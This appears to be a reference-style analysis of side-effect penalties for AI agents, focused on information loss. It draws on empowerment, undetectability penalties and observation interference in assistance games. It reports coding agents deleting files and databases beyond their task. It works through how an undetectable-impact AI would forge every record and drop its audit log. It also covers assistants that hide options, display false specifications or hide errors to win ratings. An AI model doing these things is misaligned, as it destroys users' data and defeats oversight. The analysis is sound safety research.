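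Recovering lost data can also depend on the user's precautions more than the agent's judgement. Another Hacker News commenter had asked Claude to remove an unused function, and it deleted the whole source file. It then ran a version control undo command, which the commenter said was the wrong one for the situation. The command worked only because he had told the agent to commit, or save a version, after every terminal command, so the last saved version was recent. Other commenters pointed out that an agent can delete a repository's history as easily as any other file. They recommended running the agent under a separate user account or automatically sending copies to another machine.

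Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletion requests from software, as it already did for deletions from the dashboard, and it also delays deleting the backups. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is also reconsidering its token permissions. The delay helps with a production database, whose owner is likely to notice the loss within two days, but probably not with an archive that people consult once a year.

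Confirmation prompts are another option, and Crane wants ones that an agent cannot complete by itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users require permission for particular actions, but Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers prefer to let it work on its own to save time. A prompt protects data only if the person answering it knows what the command will destroy. Crane did not know that his token could delete volumes, and the user with the photographs had asked for the renaming.

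The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures destructive behaviour by counting unauthorised writes. Such a count would include the deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS, but it would probably leave out the photographs and Gupta's files, because both users had asked the agent to rename or move them. The count also does not depend on whether a copy exists elsewhere. To measure information loss, a benchmark would have to record, for each destructive command, whether the affected person could still recover the contents, and from where.

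Even a complete snapshot restores only the data it contains, as of the time it was taken. It can't bring back a missed rental or the hours that Crane's customers spent on manual work. Another commenter noted that closing a security hole by rollback doesn't recover the information that leaked while the hole was open.

Rolling back can destroy information too. Replit's rollback discards every change since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. Someone who uses it to recover a database may therefore lose a day of good work and the best evidence of what the agent did. A user who wants to investigate has to copy the conversation elsewhere before rolling back. Cline's rollback restores the files but keeps the conversation.

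## Empowerment and undetectability

A penalty computed over files alone would count a rollback as a full repair, even if the rollback erased the conversation that showed what the agent had done. Two older ideas for limiting an agent's effects depend on information, so one might expect them to do better. The first, empowerment, measures an agent's influence in bits. The second is undetectability, under which an AI has low impact if nobody could later tell that it had ever run.

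### Influence measured in bits

Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting, and the message arrives as whatever the agent later observes. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the actions A can carry about the later observations S:

E = max over p(A) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The mutual information I is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about S. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent might use to choose its actions, so E depends on what the agent could do, not on what it will do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that if every action has one certain result, E is log₂ of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

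Suppose a robot can move in four directions and its camera shows a different picture after each move. Its empowerment over one step is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the robot covers the camera, all four moves produce the same black picture, and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. Salge and colleagues describe zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high therefore has a strong reason not to cover its camera, unless it looks far enough ahead. If it can uncover the camera in one step and move in the next, its two-step empowerment is at least 2 bits even while the camera is covered.

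Papers differ on whether S is a future observation or a future state. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, count only influence that the agent's own sensors can detect, and distinguish this from what an all-knowing observer would detect. A recent primer, *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, uses the same definition. Krakovna and colleagues define empowerment over the future state, so the robot with the covered camera still has 2 bits of empowerment. Turner and colleagues describe empowerment as control over future states but define it with future observations.

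The state-based and observation-based definitions of empowerment are easy to reconcile. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor to select the parts of the state that count, and a sensor that passes on the full state gives the state-based version. In *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), Csaky proves that for fixed sensor settings in a deterministic world, empowerment over observations can't exceed empowerment over states. When an agent covers its camera, only the observation-based version changes.

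### The overwritten record

Neither version protects the log entry M that records the hidden fact F. The figures here come from applying the definitions and do not appear in any of the papers.

Suppose the agent writes in the log and then reads it. It can make the entry read 0 or 1, so its empowerment is 1 bit. This is still true after it has written 0 over the unread entry. The state-based figure is also 1 bit before and after, because the agent can change M but not F. Empowerment measures the information that the agent can write into the world and read back. The agent hadn't written the old entry, so losing that entry doesn't change its empowerment.

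Burning the record lowers empowerment. Beforehand, the agent can set M to 0, 1 or burnt, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Afterwards, its empowerment is 0. As with relative reachability, however, the penalty is the same for burning an unrelated note or one of two copies.

Lost evidence can matter if it would have shown the agent how its actions work. Klyubin and colleagues define a contextual version of empowerment, in which the agent can use its history. Suppose the agent reports on F and its only observation is the reply, "right" or "wrong". An agent that knows F can get either reply at will, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that doesn't know F gets each reply half the time whatever it reports, so it has 0 bits.

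An agent that hasn't read the log yet also starts with an empowerment of 0. Destroying the log therefore changes the agent's empowerment only if the calculation lets the agent read the log before choosing its report. Salge and colleagues note that most calculations leave out such feedback and fix the whole sequence of actions in advance.

Measuring someone else's empowerment doesn't solve the problem either. A guard who watches a corridor on a screen can't influence what he sees, so his empowerment is 0 whether or not the robot covers the corridor camera. Csaky proves more generally that an observer can learn a hidden fact perfectly with no empowerment, and can have any amount of empowerment while learning nothing about it.

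*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines assistants that try to increase a human's empowerment. Such an assistant may choose an interface that gives the human broad influence over things that don't matter for any of her goals. The paper also examines how much an observer could learn about her goal from what happens. This quantity stays the same if someone rewires the interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome, because each outcome still identifies a goal.

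The log has the same weakness. If the agent flips the entry, M still carries the full bit about F, but a colleague who doesn't know about the flip will be wrong about F every time. Counting bits is enough only if the reader knows how to interpret them.

### Penalizing empowerment

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested minimising empowerment rather than maximising it. They would prefer a cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it does not plan to use the water there. Penalising empowerment might discourage the robot from entering such situations.

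"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests penalizing an agent's empowerment, but adds that the idea "would not quite work". A button that can cut the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, since it can either press the button or not. The penalty could also lead the agent to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

The consequences are worse for information. If the penalty uses observations and deducts 1 point per bit, the robot with four moves avoids a 2-point deduction by covering its camera. Elsewhere in the paper, Amodei and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision. An empowerment penalty would give the robot a reason to do this even if there were no mess.

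They define empowerment over states, which removes the reward for covering the camera. But they point out that if someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment even if it has little impact. A robot that makes ten moves on an open grid, each in one of four directions, can end up on any of 121 squares, which gives about 6.9 bits of empowerment. If someone records each move in a notebook, the notebook can end up with any of 4¹⁰ different contents, which gives 20 bits. The penalty therefore rewards the robot for getting rid of the notebook, and it would reward a software agent for getting rid of an audit log of its commands for the same reason.

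One could instead penalize only reductions in empowerment relative to a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues object that an agent could then replace one set of options with another without penalty. If it swapped the sushi on the conveyor belt for a vase, its empowerment might stay the same. It could likewise burn a log and put a blank form in its place. Relative reachability avoids this because it compares each state separately, so a newly reachable state can't make up for a lost one. Krakovna and colleagues add that rewarding high empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects but also encourage interference.

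Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the agent's actions. Suppose a log entry has eight binary digits. If one action can change at most one digit, the agent can reach nine versions of the entry in one step, which gives an empowerment of about 3.2 bits. If one command can rewrite the whole entry, the agent can reach 256 versions, which gives 8 bits. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), instead objects that empowerment changes suddenly with the horizon, the number of steps over which it is measured. For example, if the robot with the covered camera can also take the cap off, its empowerment is 1 bit over one step, because it can get either a black picture or a clear one, and at least 2 bits over two steps.

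Leike and colleagues suggested minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. This might remove the incentive to break the vase, but it probably wouldn't protect the log entry, because overwriting the entry is reversible under a state-based test.

### How sensing and acting limit each other

Csaky's paper gives a more general account of why control and knowledge come apart. It models everything between an agent and the world, such as cameras, tools and permissions, as an interface that carries information both ways. Suppose that at most b bits pass through the interface and that it accounts for all the dependence between the agent's actions and observations. Then

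(information from actions to observations) + (information from observations to actions) ≤ b

If b is 8 and the agent's actions account for 6 bits of what it observes, at most 2 bits of what it observes can influence what it does. An agent that uses a narrow interface mostly for control can therefore respond only a little to evidence.

Less control doesn't always mean more knowledge, because sometimes an agent can get a useful observation only by acting, for example by moving a camera or asking for access to a file. Csaky proves that if the observations that reveal a fact are available only under conditions that won't arise by themselves, the agent must have some influence over those conditions to learn the fact. A penalty on all influence could therefore prevent an agent from opening a drawer to find the keys inside.

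One of the paper's tests closely resembles the overwritten record. A hidden fact has 16 equally likely values, or 4 bits, and the agent's only objective is to predict a final value. It can inspect the fact, which leaves the final value equal to it, or overwrite the final value with 0. Either way its prediction is perfect, so it may choose to overwrite if that is even slightly easier. It then has only a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the fact. In another test, an agent that maximises empowerment spends its effort on an irrelevant 8-bit setting and also leaves all 4 bits unknown.

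Csaky's own method rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about the fact and for reaching conditions in which it can observe the fact. It penalizes control over things that affect neither the fact nor the task. The method solved every case in these tests, but Csaky designed the tests to separate the objectives and computed the results exactly in tiny worlds. Someone also has to specify which fact matters. And because the method rewards what the agent itself learns, it doesn't directly protect a colleague.

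The paper is a working draft by a single author, who discloses that a language model helped propose theorems and draft proofs. The results used here have short proofs that rely on standard inequalities, so they are probably sound, but the method's practical value is untested.

### An AI that nobody could detect

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from a different comparison. Their AI maximises

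U = u − μR

where u is a bounded score for the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is its weight. R compares the world given X, the event that the AI comes on, with the world given ¬X, the event that it stays off. To give ¬X a real chance of happening, they suggest sending the start signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it.

R compares probabilities rather than two complete states. One version uses millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measures how much the AI changes the probabilities of their combined values. The hope is that a powerful AI couldn't take over the world without affecting some of these facts.

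Another version does propose making the two worlds hard to tell apart. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a possible inhabitant of nineteenth-century London. If all the evidence available today gives no hint whether this person existed, they argue, the person's impact must have been very low. For an AI, they want

R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|) = 0

where g is the evidence left at some later time, perhaps 50 years on, b is background knowledge from before X, and E′ is the AI's own expectation.

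Applied to the log, this formula gives odd results. Suppose that the later evidence consists only of the log entry, or of two identical entries, and that nothing else depends on F:

| What the AI does | Information lost about F | R |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 0 over the only record | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| Writes a random digit over the only record | 1 bit | 0 |
| Writes a random digit over one of two records | none | 1/4 |
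| Writes the same random digit over both records | 1 bit | 0 |

Writing 0 every time is detectable because an untouched log would read 1 half the time. A random digit looks like a genuine entry when there is nothing to compare it with. If a second copy survives, the two may disagree, and the AI can bring R back to 0 by forging that copy as well. The AI therefore does better by destroying all the evidence than by destroying part of it.

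Armstrong and Levinstein's main safeguard is that the judge, represented by P, is an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power and access to all the data in a whole slice of the future, not a human inspector. Hiding evidence from people is therefore not enough. A real parcel leaves traces in the delivery van's route, the recipient's memory and the rubbish, and the AI would have to make all of them consistent with the forged log.

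Such a reasoner might detect the AI whatever it did, so they propose a further version based on random samples. R is the smallest share of the future data that the reasoner must sample for the expected ratio between the probabilities under X and ¬X, in either direction, to exceed 10. An AI that reshapes the world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny sample reveals it. As printed, R has the wrong sign for a penalty because it grows as the AI becomes harder to detect. A designer would have to use something like 1 − R.

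Sampling makes erasing a single trace less useful, but the AI still benefits from erasing most of them. Suppose that each trace in the sample doubles the ratio in favour of X and that the other data make no difference. With 4,000 traces, the reasoner needs about 0.06% of the data. If the AI erases all but 40, the reasoner needs about 6%. Erasing traces may leave new ones, which would reduce the benefit.

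The Londoner example also depends on treating impact as something that lasts. A person who harmed a neighbour could have left no evidence that survives today if all records of the neighbour were lost too. An AI that deleted a firm's bookings might likewise leave almost nothing to find after 50 years, though the customers would have noticed at the time.

Another weakness is that the AI itself estimates R. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the two probabilities are likely to be closer when the AI has difficulty predicting something. They think this helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones, but it also means that the AI's ignorance can lower the penalty. They also worry about an AI that changes how it estimates probabilities. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment when it modified itself.

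An honest log of the AI's actions would be strong evidence for X, so the penalty discourages the AI from keeping one. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest a sealed box so that people can't see whether the AI is active. The box makes the comparison between X and ¬X cleaner but supervision harder.

Armstrong and Levinstein do allow an exception for the AI's official output. If the AI stays off, another system sends a random message in its place, and R is calculated given the content of the message. The AI could therefore include a full account of what it did without increasing its penalty. But R would give it no reason to make that account accurate, and they warn that the output can still be very dangerous.

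## Assistants that interfere with what people observe

An AI that forges records to stay undetected does so because its penalty rewards it for hiding. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants must sometimes hide things from her to serve her as well as possible.

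### A shared goal and separate views

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The assistant has to learn this from her behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes the game this way, with an objective that the robot doesn't know at first.

Earlier analyses assumed both players could see the whole state of the world. In a partially observable assistance game, each player sees only its own observations and acts on its own history. The probability of each observation depends on the new state and on what both players just did, so an assistant can change what the human sees without changing anything else.

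A pair of policies, one for each player, is optimal if no other pair earns a higher expected reward. This requires the players to coordinate perfectly, and finding such a pair is probably even harder than planning in a POMDP. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient methods for a repeated game in which the human acts on what she knows and the assistant then responds to her action. But because the assistant moves last in each round of that game, it cannot interfere with what she sees before she acts.

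### Ranking signals by informativeness

Emmons and colleagues call one signal at most as informative as another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise, without knowing the state. Take two versions of the log entry M that records the hidden fact F:

- Signal A always shows F correctly.
- Signal B shows F correctly nine times in ten.

Anyone who has A can produce B by flipping the entry one time in ten. Nobody can produce A from B, so A is strictly more informative. In symbols, B is at most as informative as A if there is a fixed rule g, which may involve chance, such that

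P_B(b | s) = Σ g(b | a) · P_A(a | s) for every state s

where the sum runs over the values a that signal A can take.

*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a general proof that one signal is at least as informative as another exactly when it is at least as good for every possible decision. This ordering therefore doesn't require a designer to name a fact or a task, as attainable uncertainty and auxiliary rewards do.

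But the ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. If one camera shows whether a parcel arrived and another shows who was on duty, nobody can produce either picture from the other, so the ordering wouldn't help a designer choose which camera to give up. Attainable uncertainty about a chosen fact could rank the two.

### What counts as interference

An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give the human a more informative signal, whatever she does herself. Emmons and colleagues include the "same effect" condition because an assistant sometimes has to trade information against its other effects on the world.

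The condition simplifies the theory, since an interfering assistant can't be doing it for the sake of some physical effect. It also excludes most of the losses in the earlier examples. Overwriting the log entry changes M, which is part of the state, so leaving the entry alone doesn't have the same effect. The overwrite counts as interference only if the assistant could have made the same write and also told the human what the entry used to say. Real losses usually come with an effect that somebody wanted, or that the agent thought somebody wanted. The robot that knocked over the wet-floor sign was taking a shorter route, and the agent at PocketOS was trying to fix mismatched credentials.

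The definition also has no inaction baseline. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics cards, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The assistant can install with logging off or turn logging on first. Afterwards, the human can run an experiment, which gains her 1 point if the installation worked and loses her 2 points if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose her half a point on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked and gains half a point on average. Under this definition, an assistant that leaves logging off is interfering, even though it hasn't removed any existing information.

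In this game, the best assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the human's observations always determine the assistant's, so that the assistant has no private information, then some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. The proof replaces each interfering action with its more informative alternative and has the human mentally add the noise that interference would have caused. She then behaves exactly as before, so the pair earns the same reward. The assistant can't have private information because the human has to know when it would have interfered.

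### Hiding options to show which ones work

When the assistant does have private information, interfering may be its only way to pass it on. In another example from the paper, the human asks her computer for a list of ten CUDA versions, some of which are available, and only some of those work with her other software. Only the assistant can see which ones work. It can't message her, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then tries to install one version and earns 1 point if it is both available and compatible.

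The assistant can edit the list in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and all of them interfere except removing nothing. The best policy is to remove every incompatible version. Suppose four versions are available and two of them work. She picks a working version half the time from the full list, and always from the edited one. She doesn't need to know about the editing, since she can take the list at face value and still choose correctly. Emmons and colleagues conclude that in some games, every optimal pair of policies includes interfering actions.

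The incentive disappears if the assistant can send the human messages long enough to describe everything it sees. It can then leave the list alone and tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this fully solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. That seems right for a long technical warning, but in a list of ten versions, a mark beside each compatible one would probably tell her which ones work without removing anything.

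### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

The human may also know something that the assistant needs. Suppose she has to choose between two machines for a computing job, one with ordinary processors made by AMD and the other with ordinary processors made by Intel. She cares slightly about the brand, but much more about whether a machine is built around graphics processors. The assistant knows neither preference, and later it has to choose between a graphics machine and an ordinary one for her.

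If she sees the true specifications, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. The assistant can instead make one machine look like a graphics machine, so that her choice reveals the preference that matters. In the paper's formal version, the immediate choice is worth up to 1 point and the later one up to 10. With even odds on every preference, an honest display earns an average of 6 points (1 now and 5 later), while the disguise earns 10.5 (half a point now and 10 later).

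The human could make interference unnecessary by picking the first machine to mean "I prefer graphics machines" and the second to mean the opposite. But she would have to ignore her actual preference between the two machines and follow a code that she and the assistant had somehow agreed on, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. They prove that in some games every optimal pair requires either such a code or an assistant that interferes, even when the assistant has no private information and can send the human any message.

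The incentive disappears if the human can also send messages to the assistant, since she can then say what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking is fine for one decision but tiresome for many. This is a weak reason to show people false specifications, because one question about graphics machines would settle many later choices, and a user who found out might stop trusting anything the assistant showed her.

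### Making decisions easier

The remaining incentive depends on the human making mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of choice, in which she picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × its expected value), where β measures her reliability. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the best option more often. She also makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

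In the paper's example, a person chooses between two flags, or settings, for a command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which flag is better. With the summary, the better flag has an expected value of 4.

If β is 1, a human with the manual picks the better flag 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and averages 3.862 points. With the summary, she picks the better flag 98.2% of the time and averages 3.928. Showing her only the summary therefore earns about 0.066 points more. Neither player has any private information, so messages between them would not help.

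Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual. That is plausible, but in their model a longer manual is no harder to read. The gain comes from hiding from her when the choice matters little, which makes her more careful in those cases. The example is little evidence about whether real people do better with shorter documents.

The incentive also depends on β. At β = 0.1, the manual is better, averaging 2.60 compared with 2.39 for the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information never hurts a human whose β is close enough to 0. For large β, it does hurt if it reveals how much better the best option is but not which option that is. (The inequality is reversed in the printed statement of this second result, but the proof shows what they meant.) Multiplying all the rewards has the same effect as multiplying β, so for any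 β they can construct a game in which the assistant should interfere. There would be no incentive to interfere if the human always chose the best option, since she could read the manual and do just as well.

Of the three cases, this one is most like the kitchen robot that shut the cupboard on the expired food, and it depends just as much on predicting the person correctly.

### When more information can't hurt

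These examples seem to contradict the rule that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker. Graves recounts in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each proved this for someone who updates her beliefs correctly. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) identifies two forerunners of Good's 1967 paper, a 1931 article by Hosiasson and a better-known unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

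The human who makes mistakes is an exception because the theorem assumes that she chooses the best option. The edited CUDA list is more puzzling because both players act perfectly in that example. Emmons and colleagues resolve the puzzle by judging the assistant's whole policy instead of its single actions. Someone who knows only that the assistant removed version 3 learns less than she would from the full list, but if she also knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the edited list which versions work.

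They therefore say that a policy interferes with observations at the policy level if the assistant could have used another policy at that step that had the same effect on the state and the reward but told more to a human who knew which policy was in use. They prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference. For a given step, they choose whichever of the assistant's best policies leaves the human with the least expected entropy about the state. A more informative policy with the same effects would also be among the best, because the human could add noise to its signal herself. But it would leave her with less expected entropy than the chosen policy, so no such policy can exist.

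The theorem extends the rule about free information to two cooperating players. It guarantees only that some optimal pair of policies avoids interference, and the human's policy in that pair may be an unnatural code, as in the two-machine example. If the human behaves as the paper assumes, that example and the two-flag example also involve interference at the policy level.

Judging whole policies also gives odd results. Suppose the assistant knows that a door is locked. If it visibly tried the door, the human would learn this too, and nothing else would change. An assistant that leaves the door alone therefore counts as interfering. But replacing a thermometer's reading with the assistant's own estimate may not count as interference, as long as the human knows about the replacement.

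Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, reach a similar conclusion for a game in which an assistant can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Better information for either player never lowers what the two can achieve together. Their version needs a careful definition of noise, because replacing what the human sees with what the assistant sees formally counts as scrambling the two signals but may tell her something new. Likewise, the edited CUDA list is informative because the changes to her signal depend on what the assistant knows.

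Garber and colleagues also show that the rule fails for a human who draws no conclusions from the assistant's decision to ask her. She may do worse with better information, so a helpful assistant could have a reason to keep her less informed. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two steps ahead, which suggests that such people are common.

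The policy-level definition is therefore of limited use for a safety penalty. It depends on what a human could infer if she knew the assistant's policy, and users of a commercial assistant rarely know it. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities even when it interferes. But if a user didn't know about the editing and wanted to record every CUDA version that her supplier offered, the edited list would give her a wrong answer without any warning.

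### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated the trade-off. A human has to choose one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1. She can see only the first score, and the assistant can see the second score for some of the products. The assistant can't tell her these scores, but it can hide up to four products. She then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, based on their first scores. For any fixed number of hidden products, the assistant does best by hiding those with the lowest second scores, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

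The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting. They first let the assistant see two scores and varied β from 0.01 to 100. At β = 0.01, hiding four products worked best, which amounts to making the choice for the human. At higher β, when the human chose more reliably, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. The researchers also varied the number of visible scores from zero to five. When the assistant saw none, each additional hidden product lowered the reward, but when it saw more scores, it gained by hiding more products.

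The table gives the exact expected value of the chosen product for a human who picks at random and for one who always picks the highest score she sees, which are the two extreme cases. These figures are new calculations, not the paper's results.

| Products hidden | Random human, assistant sees 2 scores | Reliable human, assistant sees none | Reliable human, assistant sees 2 | Reliable human, assistant sees 5 |
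|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

When the human is reliable, hiding the optimal number of products gains less than 2% for an assistant that sees two scores and about 6% for one that sees all five. If the assistant could tell her the five scores, she would get about 1.48, more than with any amount of hiding. The simulation therefore supports giving assistants good ways to communicate at least as much as it supports letting them interfere. It had no human participants, and Emmons and colleagues list tests with real people as future work.

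### Flaws in the definition

Emmons and colleagues describe three flaws in their definition of an interfering action:

- It ignores what the human already knows. If she has seen which version of Linux her machine runs, and the version can't change, hiding it from her a second time may still count as interference. The reverse can also happen. An assistant that shows her the Linux version again in place of something new and useful may not be interfering, if it has no way of showing her both.
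- It compares single actions only. Suppose an assistant sends a job to one of two servers at random without telling the human which. Its alternatives are to send the job to a particular server and tell her. Neither alternative has the same effect as the random choice, so the definition doesn't count the silence as interference, although a random mixture of the two alternatives would have the same effect and tell her more.
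- It takes into account things the human would never sensibly do. The more informative action has to be more informative whatever she does. If one of her options is to shut her eyes, both actions then show her nothing, so, read literally, the definition never counts anything as interference.

They call these flaws minor because fixing them would not change their theorems. This is fair for a paper about incentives, but the flaws would matter much more in a penalty, which has to classify every action an agent takes. Attainable uncertainty avoids the problem with the Linux version because it starts from the human's history, and hiding something she already knows doesn't raise it. It also doesn't need a "same effect" condition, so it can count losses that come with something useful.

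### What this means for a penalty

A flat ban on making signals less informative would sometimes forbid the best action. In the CUDA example, it would halve the human's chance of installing a working version. It would also stop an assistant from summarising a long document, unless the full text counted as still available to the human.

A penalty with an adjustable weight does less damage. If the points in the three examples are taken at face value, editing the list is worth 0.5 to the assistant, disguising the machine 4.5 and showing the summary 0.066. A penalty of 0.1 for each interference would prevent only showing the summary. But such a penalty permits any interference that is worth more to the assistant than the penalty, so the assistant would still disguise the machine, the most misleading of the three, under penalties large enough to prevent the other two.

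That is acceptable only if the assistant's goals match the human's. In practice, developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their behaviour, and the raters don't see everything. In the talk summary *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Emmons explains that such an assistant may make its performance look better than it is, or go to excessive lengths to make a good impression. An assistant trained this way might leave logging turned off because an error message would lower its rating. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley dissertation, presents this problem alongside the results on interference and the off switch.

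A user can't easily distinguish these motives, because removing an incompatible version and removing an error message may look the same to her. If she had good reason to trust the assistant's aims, a penalty on interference would only hinder it. Otherwise, it seems worth losing an occasional helpful edit to make it harder for the assistant to hide its failures.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users about any interference and let them override it. For example, an assistant could shorten the CUDA list, note that it had removed some versions, and add a button to show them. A ban on less informative signals might still forbid the shorter list, even though attainable uncertainty would not rise, because the human could press the button.

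## Penalizing the loss of what can still be learned

A penalty on attainable uncertainty would allow the shortened CUDA list. Nobody seems to have published a side-effect penalty of exactly this kind, and Schimpf and Fluri list reasoning about uncertainty as future work for side-effect methods. The closest published proposals are Turner's 2018 version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), which uses histories, and the kitchen robot's reward, which uses V(h, s). The other penalties below, and all the calculations for the log entry M and the hidden fact F, are original to this reference.

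### Computing a penalty over beliefs

One repair is to compute an existing penalty over the agent's beliefs. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains that a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP with infinitely many states, each a belief. The agent always knows its own belief, so no policy in this belief MDP can depend on facts the agent doesn't have.

For AUP, the belief b simply takes the place of the state:

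PENALTY(b, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(b, a) − Qᵢ(b, ∅)|

With a reward for reporting F correctly, overwriting the unread entry carries a penalty of 1/2, as it did when AUP used the agent's observations. Looking at the entry carries no penalty, because the agent could have looked before reporting anyway.

Relative reachability over beliefs also penalizes the write, but it penalizes looking even more. Suppose nobody tells the agent whether its reports are right. Starting from the unread log, it can then have seven different beliefs:

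- its starting belief, in which M matches F but the agent knows neither
- four beliefs in which it is certain of both F and M
- two beliefs in which it knows that it wrote 0 or 1 into M but has no idea about F

Before the overwrite, the agent could keep the starting belief with probability 1 and reach each of the four certain beliefs with probability 1/2. After it, the agent can reach none of these five. The total loss is 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3, and averaging over seven beliefs gives an undiscounted penalty of 3/7.

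After looking, the agent can never be ignorant of F again, so it can't reach three of the seven beliefs. It also can't reach the two in which F has the other value. The total loss is 3 + 2 × 1/2 = 4, so the penalty is 4/7. Three quarters of that penalty is for lost states of ignorance. A designer could count only the beliefs in which the agent knows F, but would then have to specify which facts matter, something ordinary relative reachability doesn't require.

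### Rewarding certainty

Planning researchers already have a well-developed way of attaching rewards to beliefs. Araya, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, introduced the ρ-POMDP for problems whose purpose is to reduce uncertainty. The agent maximizes

E[Σ γᵗ · (R(sₜ, aₜ) + ρ(bₜ))]

where R is the ordinary reward and ρ depends on the agent's belief. For example, ρ could be minus the entropy of the belief. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) notes that the expected value of an entropy reward is a conditional entropy, which is the quantity that attainable uncertainty minimises.

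Still, a reward for certainty doesn't protect the log. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 points per step for each bit of uncertainty about F, and 1 point for looking. With five steps left, looking would save only half a point, so the agent doesn't look. It then loses no points by overwriting the entry, because it would have stayed uncertain anyway. With 20 steps left, looking saves about 2 points, so the agent looks, and after that it can overwrite the entry without becoming less certain.

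An agent may also get more reward by knowing less if its reward depends on its own belief. In *How to Explore with Belief*, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024) consider a rescue robot that should cover as much ground as possible but can't observe its own position. If its reward depends on the positions it believes it has visited, a lost robot scores well because it believes it could have been almost anywhere. Zamboni and colleagues call this the hallucination problem and counter it by penalizing the entropy of the robot's belief. With a good approximation of the belief, their method did nearly as well as rewarding the robot directly for the ground it covered.

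That published penalty on uncertainty applies to the agent's current uncertainty, not to what the agent or anyone else could still find out. The entropy of the agent's belief about F is 1 bit both before and after the agent overwrites the unread entry.

Any penalty in bits also needs a weight that converts bits to points. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) argue in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* that the designer doesn't have to tune this weight. They use expected free energy, a score that combines expected reward with expected information gain and comes from active inference, a theory of perception and action. If the information is measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms, its weight is always 1.

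But this depends on the units of the reward. One bit is about 0.69 nats. If a correct report is worth 1 point, an agent with this weight would give up as many as 1.19 points to look at the log, although looking adds only half a point to its expected reward. If the rewards are rescaled so that a correct report is worth 10 points, the agent would give up as many as 5.69 points for a gain of 5, which is proportionally much closer to what the information is worth. In Cooper and Velasquez's comparison, the weight that earned the most reward was 1 in two environments and 0.5 in the other three. A weight of 1 may be a reasonable default for exploring, but it doesn't determine how many points a side-effect penalty should deduct for a lost bit.

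Their proofs also require that gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged. A lab test that uses up the only blood sample would break this condition.

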